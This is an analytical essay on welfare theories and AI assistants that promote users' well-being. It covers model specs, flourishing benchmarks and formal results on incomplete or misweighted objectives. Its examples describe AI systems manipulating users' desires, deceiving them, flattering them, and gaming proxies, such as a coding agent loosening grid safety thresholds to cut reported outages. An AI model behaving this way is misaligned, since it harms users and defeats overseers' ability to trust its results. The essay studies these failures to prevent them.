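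Reichlin treats people's desires as evidence of what is good for them, whereas a desire theory holds that the desires make it good. The difference matters if a system can change what people want. If a system persuaded a whole town to stop wanting to go out, going out would, on his view, still be as good for the residents as before. But researchers who then ran the five tests would get the wrong answer, because the evidence would have changed. The tests are therefore safest when the system hasn't already influenced the people taking them.

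### Whether the list is arbitrary

Critics ask why these goods are on the list and not others. Reichlin answers with his tests, and adds that the lists overlap more than critics suggest. Relationships, knowledge and achievement appear on all the main lists, and autonomy and aesthetic experience appear on nearly all. Most of the disagreement is about things like religion, play and virtue.

That overlap is reassuring about friendship, but it helps designers much less where they most need it, in choosing between the woman's three plans. Fletcher's list includes happiness and pleasure but not freedom, so a system working from it would have a good reason to choose plan C, in which the system does nearly everything for her and her comfort is highest. Reichlin's list includes freedom and probably leaves out pleasure, so a system working from it would have a good reason to let her keep driving under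 plan A.

### Goods that leave a person cold

Suppose the system enrols the woman in a geology course. She learns a great deal, but she doesn't enjoy it and never sees the point of it. If knowledge is good for people whatever they think of it, the course has made her life better. Many philosophers find this hard to believe, because they think something that is good for a person ought to have some appeal for her.

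One reply is that many of the goods already involve the right attitudes. Nobody can be a friend, for example, without caring about the other person. Reichlin thinks this doesn't go far enough, because someone can drift into a friendship, and care about her friend, without ever having wanted friendship. He replies instead that most people who try the goods on his list come to value them. He admits that a few never will, and that autonomy may be worth less to someone who finds making decisions distressing. So the objection still applies to the woman if she is one of the few.

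A hybrid theory deals with it directly. Parfit suggested, at the end of the essay in which he distinguished the three families of theory, that what is good for people may be to have the good things on the list and also to want or enjoy them. Either half alone might be worth little or nothing. We can write a simple version as an objective:

Σ gᵢ · aᵢ

Here gᵢ is how much of good i a person has, and aᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how much she values it. The geology course might give her a lot of knowledge, say 8, but if she doesn't value it at all, the product is 0. The forged calls from her daughter also score 0 for friendship, however much she values them, because they involve no real contact with her daughter. Getting both cases right is a considerable advantage of this formula.

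The formula also removes the incentive to talk her out of her outings, because a fall in aᵢ lowers the score. The system can still raise the score by making her value things that are easy to supply. Suppose she has excellent access to music, with a g of 9, but little interest in it, with an a of 0.2. Raising her interest to 0.8 would add 5.4 points. If her friendships have a g of 3 and an a of 0.9, finding her enough company to raise g to 5 would add only 1.8, so the system would do better by teaching her to love music. This seems much less sinister than Parfit's addictive drug, since music is worth loving and good teachers do the same thing. But if designers treated the a's as shares of her interest that had to add up to 1, the system could again raise the score by turning her away from whatever was hard to provide.

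People often take their health and freedom for granted, and on a strict version of the hybrid view, these goods do nothing for them until they start to value them. The philosopher Richard Arneson rejected the requirement that people must value a good to benefit from it. He imagined a woman called Samantha who loves someone and is loved in return but has no positive attitude towards it, and he thought the love could still make her life better. A looser version of the hybrid view would count a good if the person would value it after noticing it, which works well for health. But an AI system would then have to predict the person's reaction, and it may also determine what they notice.

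### A list with no weights

Reichlin deliberately doesn't rank his six goods. People can prioritize them differently, and someone can live well with very little of one of them. This is a strength in a theory of welfare, because there are many kinds of good life. But a system choosing between plans A, B and C needs weights for the goods, which Reichlin doesn't provide.

Theories with a single good have this problem too, since a hedonist still has to decide how much pain counts against pleasure. The obvious reply is to let the woman set the weights herself. The list would still be useful, because the system could use it to decide what to ask her about, including goods she has taken for granted, and to avoid counting a passing craving as much as a friendship. A list is much easier to defend as a set of things to check than as a sum to maximise.

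### Capabilities and what counts as help

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, use Sen's and Nussbaum's ideas to define when an AI system really helps someone. They begin with the fact that people have to convert what they own into a way of living:

b = f(x; s, c)

In this formula, x stands for the resources a person has, c for her characteristics, such as her eyesight, and s for the conditions of her society. The function f is the way she uses her resources. The result, b, lists what she manages to do and be. Her freedom, Q, is the set of all the b's she could reach by choosing different resources and different ways of using them.

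If the woman's night vision fails, she still has her car, but Q shrinks because she can no longer drive to evening choir practice. An AI system counts as a resource in this model, and so does information about how to use it. A system that found her a reliable taxi would restore evening choir practice to Q without changing her eyesight or her car.

b has a separate entry for each part of her life, and these entries are never combined into a single score. London and Heidari prefer this to a utility function, which is based on the assumption that everything in a life fits on one scale and that any part may be traded for any other. They hold that people have a right to a basic minimum in each part of life. Beyond that minimum, what matters most depends on a person's own plans.

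Whether help counts as assistance or is merely trivial also depends on those plans. In an earlier formal model, a robot assists someone whenever it works towards a goal she has set. London and Heidari object that this definition includes goals with little connection to her well-being and puts no limits on the robot's methods. Making up for something a person can't do isn't enough either. The help has to let her pursue projects that matter to her. An app that reads small print aloud would do little for the woman if everything she cares about is sung or spoken, but it could greatly help someone who loves crosswords.

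They use the same model to describe ways that help can go wrong, including deception, domination and unjustified paternalism. If the system got the woman to choir by falsely telling her that the library was closed, she would be doing something valuable, but the system's means would be unacceptable. A score based only on what she ended up doing would not reflect the deception.

London and Heidari want the model to give engineers and ethicists a common vocabulary. They don't intend anyone to program it into a machine and automate the ethical checks. That seems wise, because a system that tried to measure Q would run into all the difficulties of counting options.

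### Training for flourishing

Laukkonen and colleagues are more ambitious, since they want developers to train models to support flourishing. They draw on research that judges flourishing by health, life satisfaction, sense of purpose, character and close relationships. They decline to choose among hedonism, desire theories, objective lists and perfectionism, the view that living well means developing human capacities such as courage and practical wisdom. They expect the goods to support one another, as when a person's virtues help her reach her goals and reaching them makes her happy. That often happens, but a system needs guidance most when the goods conflict.

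Laukkonen and colleagues propose changes at most stages of building a model. Developers usually filter harmful text out of the training data. Laukkonen and colleagues would also add considerate discussion and ethical thought from different cultures, using synthetic examples where real ones are scarce. Later in training, they would score traits such as honesty and helpfulness separately instead of merging them into one number. They would also train on long interactions, so that a model could learn when to resist a passing wish that conflicts with a user's stated long-term goals. Once the model was in use, its memory could give the user's long-term projects priority over impulses.

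Scoring each good separately makes it easier to see which ones a model's replies sacrifice. Developers still need to weight the goods, because they have to decide which of two replies to reward when one is more honest and the other more comforting.

The danger is that a company's idea of the good life becomes everyone's. The main safeguard Laukkonen and colleagues propose is consent. If the woman has asked the system to keep her going to choir through the winter, it can remind her of that when she wants to stay in. But the system is imposing its own view if it has decided for itself that choir is good for her. She should also be free to choose a system that simply does what she asks.

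They also want many organisations, rather than a few laboratories, to shape models. Communities could adapt a general model to their own values, and a parent could buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. On disputed ethical questions, a model could present the whole range of defensible answers or let the user choose a perspective. Laukkonen and colleagues cite evidence that standard alignment training makes models' answers less varied and less representative of the range of human opinion, so developers would have to work to get this variety.

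They concede that no version of this is neutral. They would build on values that leave room for liberty and pluralism, and they acknowledge that some traditions reject those values. A practical weakness is that choice protects only people who use it. If a system had gradually persuaded the woman to want less, she would have no complaint that might lead her to switch.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

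In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Anthropic's model to attend to a user's immediate wishes, deeper goals, autonomy and well-being. As Dataconomy reports, they want it to consider "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests". For well-being, they rely on what people have generally learned about being good for someone rather than on a fixed list. By that standard, honesty, real connections with others and support for a person's growth count as care, while flattery and encouraging isolation count as harmful.

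Under its guidelines, Claude should mostly use its judgement to balance these considerations when they conflict. But if a user wants help with something legal that endangers only herself, Claude should generally lean towards her autonomy. Claude should also consider whether a person would endorse relying on it if she thought about it. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and that is fine. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it can give that support while showing that it cares about her having other people to turn to.

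OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and doing work they can rely on. Of freedom, stability and comfort, only freedom closely resembles one of the five values, human agency.

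OpenAI gives fuller guidance on conflicts between what a user asks for and what she might want after more thought. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the new passage, which gives the example of an angry email that the user may regret sending. The model can point this out and help her reflect, but it mustn't treat its guess about what she would eventually decide as a decision she has made. OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. Isaiah Berlin made much the same objection to rulers who claimed to know people's real selves.

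If the woman told her assistant to cancel choir for the year because she was tired, under either document it would probably mention how much choir has meant to her, perhaps suggest missing a month, and then cancel if she still wanted to. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI relies on rules of action to guide its models, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. OpenAI has also removed its sections telling models to love humanity and be curious, which it classed as guidance on style. Mowshowitz thinks that was a mistake. Laukkonen and colleagues had cited the same instructions as a sign that the Spec was starting to cover character.

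OpenAI has treated dependence partly as a matter of age and distress. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August 2026 update that clarified which kinds of relationship a model may have with teenagers. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests of emotional reliance. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported a 65 to 80 percent reduction in replies that fell short of what it wanted.

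Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as described. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* page says that the document covers its general-access models, and that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

### Scoring models on the goods they support

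Outside researchers have begun to test models on such goods. In 2025, Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues released HumanAgencyBench, which covers six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, not manipulating users' values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and keeping social boundaries. Language models write the users' messages and grade the replies.

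The assistants tested gave low to moderate support for agency, with large differences between companies. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. Someone who saw only the total score would miss that weakness, though value manipulation is the behaviour Berlin would have worried about most. More capable models weren't consistently more supportive.

The Flourishing AI Benchmark, also from 2025, is closer to a philosopher's list. It has 1,229 questions covering seven areas: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances, and faith. Language models again judge the answers. Of the 28 models in the first round, the best scored 72 out of 100, and scores were lowest on faith, character, and meaning.

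The benchmark combines the seven scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the seventh root. A model that scores 80 in six areas, including health, and 40 in faith gets a total of about 72.5. Ten more points for faith would add 2.3 to the total, while ten more for health would add 1.2. This discourages developers from neglecting any area, but it also determines how much each area counts, without any say from the user. A model that adapted well to a contented atheist could lose marks for saying too little about faith.

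Both benchmarks tested models that newer ones have since replaced, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. A more lasting limitation is that they grade only what a model writes. As Laukkonen and colleagues note, current tests of flourishing mostly use single questions and answers. Suppose the woman asks whether she should stop driving. A model that asks about her eyesight, explains the alternatives and leaves the decision to her deserves full marks, but those marks wouldn't show whether she still gets to choir in March. In the three-week trial of flattering chatbots, even people's feelings just after a conversation were a poor guide to how they were doing later.

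Following people's lives is harder because, as The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* points out, well-being depends on so much else that one product's effect is difficult to isolate. Laukkonen and colleagues recommend long studies that track mood, loneliness, autonomy and skill, and quicker measures that might predict those studies' results. One such measure is whether an assistant helps someone finish a task while also teaching them to do it alone. If the woman's system helped her book a train, a grader could check the transcript for a clear explanation, but to find out whether she had learned anything, someone would have to let her book the next one without the system.

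## What happens when a component is left out or given the wrong weight

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a simple model in which an AI system eventually uses up any component of welfare that its objective leaves out. This is a problem if welfare has several components, but if it is a single good, the objective can leave out everything else, since the rest matters only as a means to that good.

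### The omission theorem

In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and is better off with more of any of them. Resources are limited, and increasing any attribute uses more of them. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. Designers give a machine an objective that rises with some of the attributes but leaves out at least one, and the machine keeps changing the world until its score is as high as possible.

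The theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. Suppose the objective omits freedom, and the process has settled while the retired woman still has some freedom left. The machine could take a little of it away without lowering its score, then raise its score by using the released resources for comfort, so the state wasn't final. It would take her freedom only to get those resources, since nothing in its objective counts against freedom.

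Suppose the woman's utility is √freedom + √stability + √comfort, so each extra unit of a component adds less utility than the one before. The three components share 12 units of resources. She starts with 6 units of freedom and 3 each of stability and comfort. Her AI system gives no weight to freedom, and splits any units it takes from freedom equally between stability and comfort.

| Freedom | Stability | Comfort | System's score | Her utility |
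|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 5.91 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.69 | 5.69 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

As the system takes away her freedom, its score rises throughout. Her utility rises to 6.00, the highest possible, and then falls, slowly at first and then fast. Taking the first unit of freedom raises her utility by 0.06, and taking the last lowers it by 0.79.

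A system with the correct objective could make the same changes up to 4, 4 and 4 and then stop. A trial that ended there would give the same good result with either objective, so its success is no evidence that the objective is safe. Marklund and colleagues describe a more realistic case, in which a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. Outages fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. Chatbots that flatter users are a milder real case, since users' approval is only part of what is good for them.

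### How bad an omission can get

The theorem doesn't show that the woman ends up worse off than she started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second result shows that, under two conditions, optimization eventually pushes utility below any given level, including the one she started at. The first condition, compactness, is that for every level of utility, the affordable states that reach it form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the floors. Loosely, if you go far enough in any direction, you either run out of resources or make things worse than that level. The second condition is that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

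In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak in one way, because a lower limit on a component can stop a person's utility from falling further. The woman's utility stops falling at 4.90 because her freedom can't go below zero. Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value, and an incomplete objective can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad a life can get.

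He proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute start above its floor and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor be worse than the starting state. The person in the example meets this condition because she starts with 6 units of freedom and a utility of 5.91, and without any freedom her utility can be at most 4.90. If she had started with 11 units of freedom and half a unit each of stability and comfort, her utility would have been 4.73, and even the system that took all her freedom would have left her slightly better off. A partial objective is therefore most dangerous for someone whose life is already fairly well balanced.

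These results can't refute hedonism, because they assume that utility depends on more than one attribute. They also don't show that designers should include every good that might matter. Suppose freedom is not part of welfare, and the woman's utility is just √stability + √comfort. Her best allocation is then 6 units of each, which gives a utility of 4.90. A system that wrongly promoted freedom as well would provide only 4 units of stability and 4 of comfort, for a utility of 4.00. She would lose 18 percent of the best possible utility, exactly the same proportion as if freedom did matter and the system ignored it.

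We can break the tie by asking how bad it is to have none of a component. If we replace the square roots with logarithms, there is no limit to how bad losing her freedom could be, while including freedom unnecessarily would still do only limited harm. So the case for including a doubtful component depends on whether a life without it would be somewhat poorer or hardly worth living. Anyone who reacts to Raz's man in the pit as Raz did will probably want to include freedom.

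### Remedies for a missing component

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two main remedies and then combine them. One is to make the machine keep every omitted attribute at its current level, which is roughly the aim of an impact penalty. Any rise in the machine's score is then a real gain for the person. But with freedom fixed at 6, the woman's system can't improve on the existing split of the other 6 units into 3 and 3, so she stays at 5.91.

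The other remedy is for the person to update the objective regularly. The proof that this works assumes an efficient machine, one that sacrifices omitted attributes only as far as its gains require. If the machine might destroy a lot of her freedom for a tiny gain in comfort, the only safe choice is to turn it off immediately. With an efficient machine, the person should choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the extra utility they yield for a given amount of resources. At the starting point, stability and comfort each yield about 0.29 per extra unit and freedom about 0.20, so the right initial objective ignores freedom. This objective does harm only if nobody replaces it once all three attributes reach 4. The person therefore has to be able to change the objective, and the machine mustn't change the world faster than she can react.

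Combining the remedies works best. In each round, the objective contains only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds the rest constant. The woman's system might first trade freedom for comfort until both are at 4.5, with stability held at 3, and then raise stability. Under further assumptions about the shapes of the utility and resource functions, this process leads to the best possible state.

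Neth objects that the designers would need to measure every attribute and how much it matters, and that they used a partial objective because they couldn't do this. His own suggestion, "chill optimization", requires only that people can tell whether things are getting better or worse. They stop the system when things get worse and try to build a better objective. This avoids the final collapse in the example. But harm can appear late, and it can have causes other than the system. If the woman's closest friend died, her life would get worse however well the system was doing. She might also fail to notice harm, for example if a system talked her out of her outings.

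### Nothing left out, but the wrong exchange rates

An objective can also include everything a person cares about and still combine it wrongly. Neth gives the example of designers who add up two attributes because they have no idea what the weights should be. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies such objectives and calls them tradeoff proxies. A tradeoff proxy is a continuous function of all the attributes the person cares about and increases with each of them. It can differ from her real utility only in how much of one attribute it trades for another.

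Their main result on these proxies assumes that the attributes can't grow without limit. The frontier is the set of states in which nobody can increase one attribute without reducing another. For any point on the frontier, some tradeoff proxy has its highest value there, so a powerful enough optimizer of that proxy will end up at that point or very close to it. If the worst point on the frontier is terrible, some objective that values everything the person values will lead to it.

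In the woman's case, the frontier consists of every way of dividing the 12 units. Utility is lowest, at √12 = 3.46, when all 12 go to one component. The table shows the division she would end up with under each of several objectives.

| What the system maximises | Freedom | Stability | Comfort | Her utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √freedom + √stability + √comfort | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6.00 |
| The same, with freedom's weight halved | 1.33 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 5.77 |
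| The same, with freedom's weight doubled | 8 | 2 | 2 | 5.66 |
| The same, with freedom left out | 0 | 6 | 6 | 4.90 |
| 1.1 × freedom + stability + comfort | 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.46 |

The last objective does her more harm than leaving freedom out, even though it omits nothing and its exchange rates near the best point are within 10 percent of hers. The harm arises because its rates never change, while hers do. She would swap comfort for freedom one for one when she has 4 units of each, but not when she is down to her last unit of comfort. By contrast, the objectives with square roots tolerate large errors in the weights. So designers who take a single weight from a survey also need to know how it changes as a person gets more or less of each good.

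How much can go wrong depends on what is feasible. A tradeoff proxy leads to the frontier, so it won't leave the woman with nothing of any component. Such a proxy can reach the worst state of all only if there is a feasible state that, compared with each of the others, is better in some respect and worse in another. Cross and colleagues think this is possible but not very natural. Partial catastrophes are much easier to find. In their example, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Some tradeoff proxy would have it serve as many meals as possible and give up all customer satisfaction.

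Two of their other results are about objectives that agree with people almost everywhere. If there are finitely many states and people consider none of them perfect, an error about one state is enough to allow a catastrophic objective. They imagine a railway junction with two switches and four settings. The machine scores three settings exactly as people do, but gives the highest score to the fourth, where the trains crash. If the states form a continuum, no test that allows even a tiny rate of error can exclude every catastrophic objective, because the machine's scores can have a narrow spike at the worst state.

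These proofs show that bad objectives exist, but not how likely training is to produce one, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge. The spike looks contrived, and they expect most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be well aligned. That is less reassuring about exchange rates, because adding up three components with fixed weights is about the simplest thing designers could do, and it produced the worst result in the table.

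### Evidence from trained systems

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) compared different kinds of error in four simulations: road traffic, pandemic policy, an Atari game and insulin dosing. They wrote a true reward for each simulation, then trained models on nine flawed versions in total. As they made the models larger, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases.

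Wrong weights caused trouble in one of four cases, where the objective penalized lane changes too little. Other errors, such as omitting a cost or measuring the wrong quantity, caused trouble in four of five. This fits the square-root rows of the table, where a wrong weight does less harm than an omission. But in the Atari game, a wrong weight that looked harmless as the models grew did reduce the true reward with longer training, after both rewards had risen together for a time.

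The clearest omission was in the pandemic simulation, where one objective counted health and economic costs but ignored political ones. Larger models learned to impose restrictions before there was much visible sign of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but would have been very unpopular. In four of the five harmful cases, the models' behaviour changed suddenly at some model size, so testing only the small models would have given little warning. For example, when the objective was average speed instead of journey time, small models let a car merge onto the motorway, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road so that everybody else could go faster.

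Nine cases are too few to establish how often wrong weights do harm, and the networks were small by current standards. But the experiments show that early success and sudden failure can happen in trained systems as well as in the algebra.

### Whether one good can carry the others

A defender of a single good can reply that it brings the others with it. If the woman is free, she can get comfort for herself, so freedom and comfort don't compete as the theorem assumes. This is a good reply if freedom means having resources she can spend as she likes, because with 12 units of them she could choose to split them 4, 4 and 4 herself.

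Using freedom often means giving some of it up, so a system rewarded for the woman's freedom may try to stop her from using it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses this kind of mistake. Adapting its example, suppose the woman has 98 ordinary weeks worth 0, then a tedious week of preparation worth −1, and then a week on tour with the choir worth 100. She averages 0.99 a week. Now suppose the system scores any week in which she is packed and ready to leave as 5 instead of −1. By its scoring, she averages 1.05 a week if it lets her go and 5 if it keeps her waiting for ever. It therefore keeps her waiting, and her real average falls to −1.

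The mistake does this much harm when both the thing she really wants can't happen often and the means to it can go on indefinitely while being worse for her than ordinary life. Marklund and colleagues prove the result only for a simple three-state world, but they expect it to apply more widely. They also show that common methods of learning from people's choices encourage the mistake, because people often choose things for what they lead to. A system that sees someone choose vegetables over ice cream may conclude that she likes the taste.

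The reply works better for a person deciding how to live than for a system trying to maximise her freedom. A measure that excluded options she could never use might avoid the problem, but it would have to include some assumption about what she wants her options for.

### Stopping before the extreme

Another reply accepts that the objective is incomplete and limits how hard the system pursues it. In their work on catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. The system starts from a default way of behaving, P₀, and chooses a new one, P, to maximise

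λ × (expected score under P) − (distance of P from P₀)

The distance is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and λ sets how hard the system optimizes. At λ = 0 the system keeps to the default, and as λ grows it approaches full maximization. They prove that however little information about people's real preferences an objective is allowed to contain, some objective within that limit does better than the default when combined with some λ. This requires only that the best available defaults sometimes differ in how well they turn out.

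Developers already do something similar when they keep a chatbot close to its original model during training, or stop training early. The theorem shows that a good λ exists, but it doesn't include a method for finding it. In the woman's case, designers would have to stop near 4 units of freedom, and the system's own score doesn't indicate where that point is.

Cross and colleagues point to quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. Instead of taking the highest-scoring action, a quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top tenth. Suppose a system is choosing among 100 ordinary plans for the woman, and the highest-scoring one would be a disaster. A maximiser would certainly choose it, while a quantilizer would choose it one time in ten. That is an improvement, but not nearly enough for a system that makes such choices every week.

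A system may also stop short of the extreme by accident. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that errors in approximation, estimation and optimization prevent models from satisfying their objectives perfectly. These errors might protect the woman from the most extreme results of a bad objective, but they might also give her system different weights from the ones its designers chose.

### When goods don't compete

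Everything so far depends on how resources trade off. Neth gives a case in which leaving something out does no harm. Suppose comfort is always worth twice as much to the woman as freedom, and a unit of either always takes the same amount of resources. She should then put everything into comfort, and an objective that ignored freedom would be perfect. Her choice among the three plans is less extreme. Moving from plan B, the serviced flat, to plan C, where the system does nearly everything, increases both her freedom and her comfort. Only the choice between C and A, where she still drives, requires her to give up some of one for the other.

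A good list of components would also make the designers' task easier than Marklund and colleagues' proof suggests. Their proof that a safe objective needs an impractical amount of information assumes that learning the value of one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, reveals nothing about the others. If freedom, stability and comfort are what matters, this assumption is false. If you know that 4, 4 and 4 is good for the woman, you can infer that 4.1, 4 and 3.9 is nearly as good. Marklund and colleagues doubt that such generalisation would solve the problem, but they leave a full treatment for later work.

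### What would decide between these views

According to Cross and colleagues, the missing proof would start from a realistic account of which objectives training tends to produce, and calculate how often a system that passed the tests would still do serious harm. They suggest assuming that training favours simple objectives, but the result would depend on how simplicity is measured.

Researchers could make progress sooner with an experiment. Like Pan and colleagues, they would define the true utility themselves, but for a few hundred simulated households with different resources. They would train some systems on all three components, some on each component alone, and some on all three with wrong weights, using both fixed and changing exchange rates. They would then increase the systems' size, their training time, and the number of plans they could consider.

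If promoting freedom also promotes the other goods, the systems trained on freedom alone should do nearly as well as those trained on the full objective, even at the highest level of optimization. If limiting optimization is a practical remedy, a stopping point chosen in half of the households should also work in the other half. And if competition for resources causes the harm, the harm should mostly disappear in households where the three goods support one another.

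A simulation can't show which kind of household the woman lives in. To learn that, researchers would have to give real people assistants that promote one good and measure over months what happens to the others, including goods the people have stopped asking for.

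## How the components are measured, and what people say they would trade

To follow people for months, researchers need a way to measure each component of their welfare. They can ask people about it, study their choices, or check facts about their lives. The table shows how each method might work for the retired woman.

| Component | What she reports | What she chooses | What someone else could check |
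|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | How happy she felt yesterday, or how satisfied she is with her life | Whether she would skip an outing to rest | How well she sleeps |
| Preference satisfaction | Whether she is getting what she wants out of life | Which plan she picks | How many of her requests anyone met |
| Freedom | How free she feels to decide how she lives | What she would pay to keep her car | Where she could get to this week |
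| Stability | How sure she feels of keeping her home | Whether she reserves a serviced flat | The state of her roof and her savings |

Asking is the only direct way to find out how someone feels. But Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, warn that answers may depend too much on recent events and too little on lasting changes in people's lives. Someone can also feel free when her car won't start, or secure under loose roof tiles, so asking how she feels may not show how free or secure she is.

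The usual questions also leave out parts of welfare. In 2011, Britain's statistics office began asking people four questions: how satisfied they were with their lives, how happy and how anxious they had felt the day before, and how worthwhile they found what they did. None is about freedom or security.

Unlike ratings alone, choices show how much people value one good relative to another, but they don't show how a person will feel. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues asked people which of two options they would choose and which would give them greater well-being. The answers usually matched, with some systematic exceptions. A sense of control over one's life helped explain people's choices even after the researchers accounted for predicted well-being. Choices can also reflect habit, or desires that people have lowered to match what is available.

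Outside indicators of people's welfare are harder to improve through flattery than their own reports of it. But an inspector who counts the places a woman can reach still has to decide which ones matter, and he can find her roof sound without learning whether she lies awake worrying about it. Someone also has to decide how to combine the indicators. The United Nations' Human Development Index combines longevity, education and national income using weights that aren't based on evidence about what people want.

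### When a 6 is worse than a 5

People also use rating scales differently. Suppose the woman and her neighbour are each asked to rate their comfort from 0 to 10. The neighbour reports his or her true level. The woman dislikes complaining, and her answer is always 4 plus half her true level. If her true level is 4 and the neighbour's is 5, she will answer 6 and the neighbour will answer 5. A system that helped whoever reported less comfort would help the neighbour, even though the woman is less comfortable. If it did help the woman, it would underestimate the benefit, because a true gain of 2 points would raise her answer by only 1.

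One remedy is to ask calibration questions, which have the same objective answer for everyone. Suppose the woman and the neighbour both rate two drawings whose correct scores are 2 and 8. The neighbour answers 2 and 8, and the woman answers 5 and 8. Each of her answers is 4 plus half the correct score, so the system can work back from her comfort score of 6 to a true level of 4.

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, put calibration questions to about 3,350 people. They found substantial differences, related to demographics, in how people used the scale. So if older people report more comfort than younger people, part of the gap may come from how the two groups answer. Correcting for people's general habits in using the scale changed the results of some standard analyses. But people may also have habits specific to one subject.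 If someone exaggerates only their comfort, their ratings of drawings won't reveal it.

### What 4,600 Americans said they would choose

To find weights for combining several goods, economists estimate marginal utilities. The marginal utility of a good is how much better off a person would be with a little more of it, given what she already has. In the example where the woman had 6 units of freedom and 3 of comfort, another unit of comfort was worth about 0.29 to her and another unit of freedom about 0.20. The marginal utility of comfort relative to freedom was therefore about 1.4. For small changes in several goods at once,

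change in utility ≈ Σ (marginal utility of good j) × (change in good j)

In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, Benjamin and colleagues estimated these weights from hypothetical choices. They first compiled 136 aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology, economics and their own discussions. In December 2011 they recruited American adults online and based their main results on 4,608 of them. The sample was varied but not representative of the country.

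Each person made 30 choices between two options, which differed over the next four years in two, three, four or six aspects. For example, one option might make her financial security somewhat higher, while the other made her physical comfort much higher. She said which she preferred and how strongly. Because a computer picked the aspects and the size of the differences at random, the researchers could estimate how much each aspect affected people's answers. A weight of 0.32 means that moving an aspect's "much higher" rating from one option to the other shifted the average answer by 32 percent of the response scale.

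In some choices people decided only for themselves, and in others they voted on a policy that would affect everyone in the country. The table gives the weights for both, with ranks among the 108 aspects that appeared in both.

| Aspect | For themselves: weight (rank) | For everyone: weight (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall well-being of oneself and one's family | 0.46 (1) | 0.33 (3) |
| Financial security | 0.34 (6) | 0.28 (8) |
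| Security about life and the future | 0.33 (8) | 0.26 (12) |
| Many options and the freedom to choose among them | 0.32 (9) | 0.35 (1) |
| Life satisfaction | 0.31 (11) | 0.18 (53) |
| How much of the time one feels happy | 0.27 (31) | 0.20 (41) |
| How happy one feels | 0.26 (39) | 0.23 (24) |
| Order and stability in one's life | 0.24 (48) | 0.18 (56) |
| Freedom from pain | 0.24 (49) | 0.26 (10) |
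| Physical comfort | 0.23 (54) | 0.12 (88) |
| Getting the things one wants out of life | 0.22 (60) | 0.15 (79) |

The ranks make the differences look bigger than they are. Feeling happy ranks 30 places below freedom of choice, but its weight is only about a fifth lower. The standard errors are about 0.017, so the survey can't establish whether people care more about financial security or freedom of choice, but it gives fairly good evidence that they would put either ahead of feeling a little happier.

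Of the two parts of stability, people gave a high weight to security but a much lower one to order and stability in their lives. If the woman is like them, plan B would appeal to her mainly because she could count on keeping the serviced flat, and its fixed routine would add rather little.

A desire theorist can accept the low rank for getting what one wants by pointing out that the aspects ranked above it are the things people want.

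When people voted on policy, freedom of choice rose to first place among the shared aspects. Freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power, which appeared only in the policy choices, scored higher still, at 0.39. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that people deciding for others prefer to give them more options, which reduces the need to pick particular outcomes for them. That seems sensible for a company designing one assistant for millions of users, but less clearly right for an assistant that has known one person for years.

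### Age, politics and the preferences people wish they had

Respondents older than 45 ranked freedom of choice 5th for themselves, while younger respondents ranked it 35th. It was the only aspect in the older group's top ten that the younger group gave much less weight. This is some reason to doubt the stereotype that older people mainly want to be looked after, although answers from everyone over 45 are weak evidence of what a woman of 78 wants.

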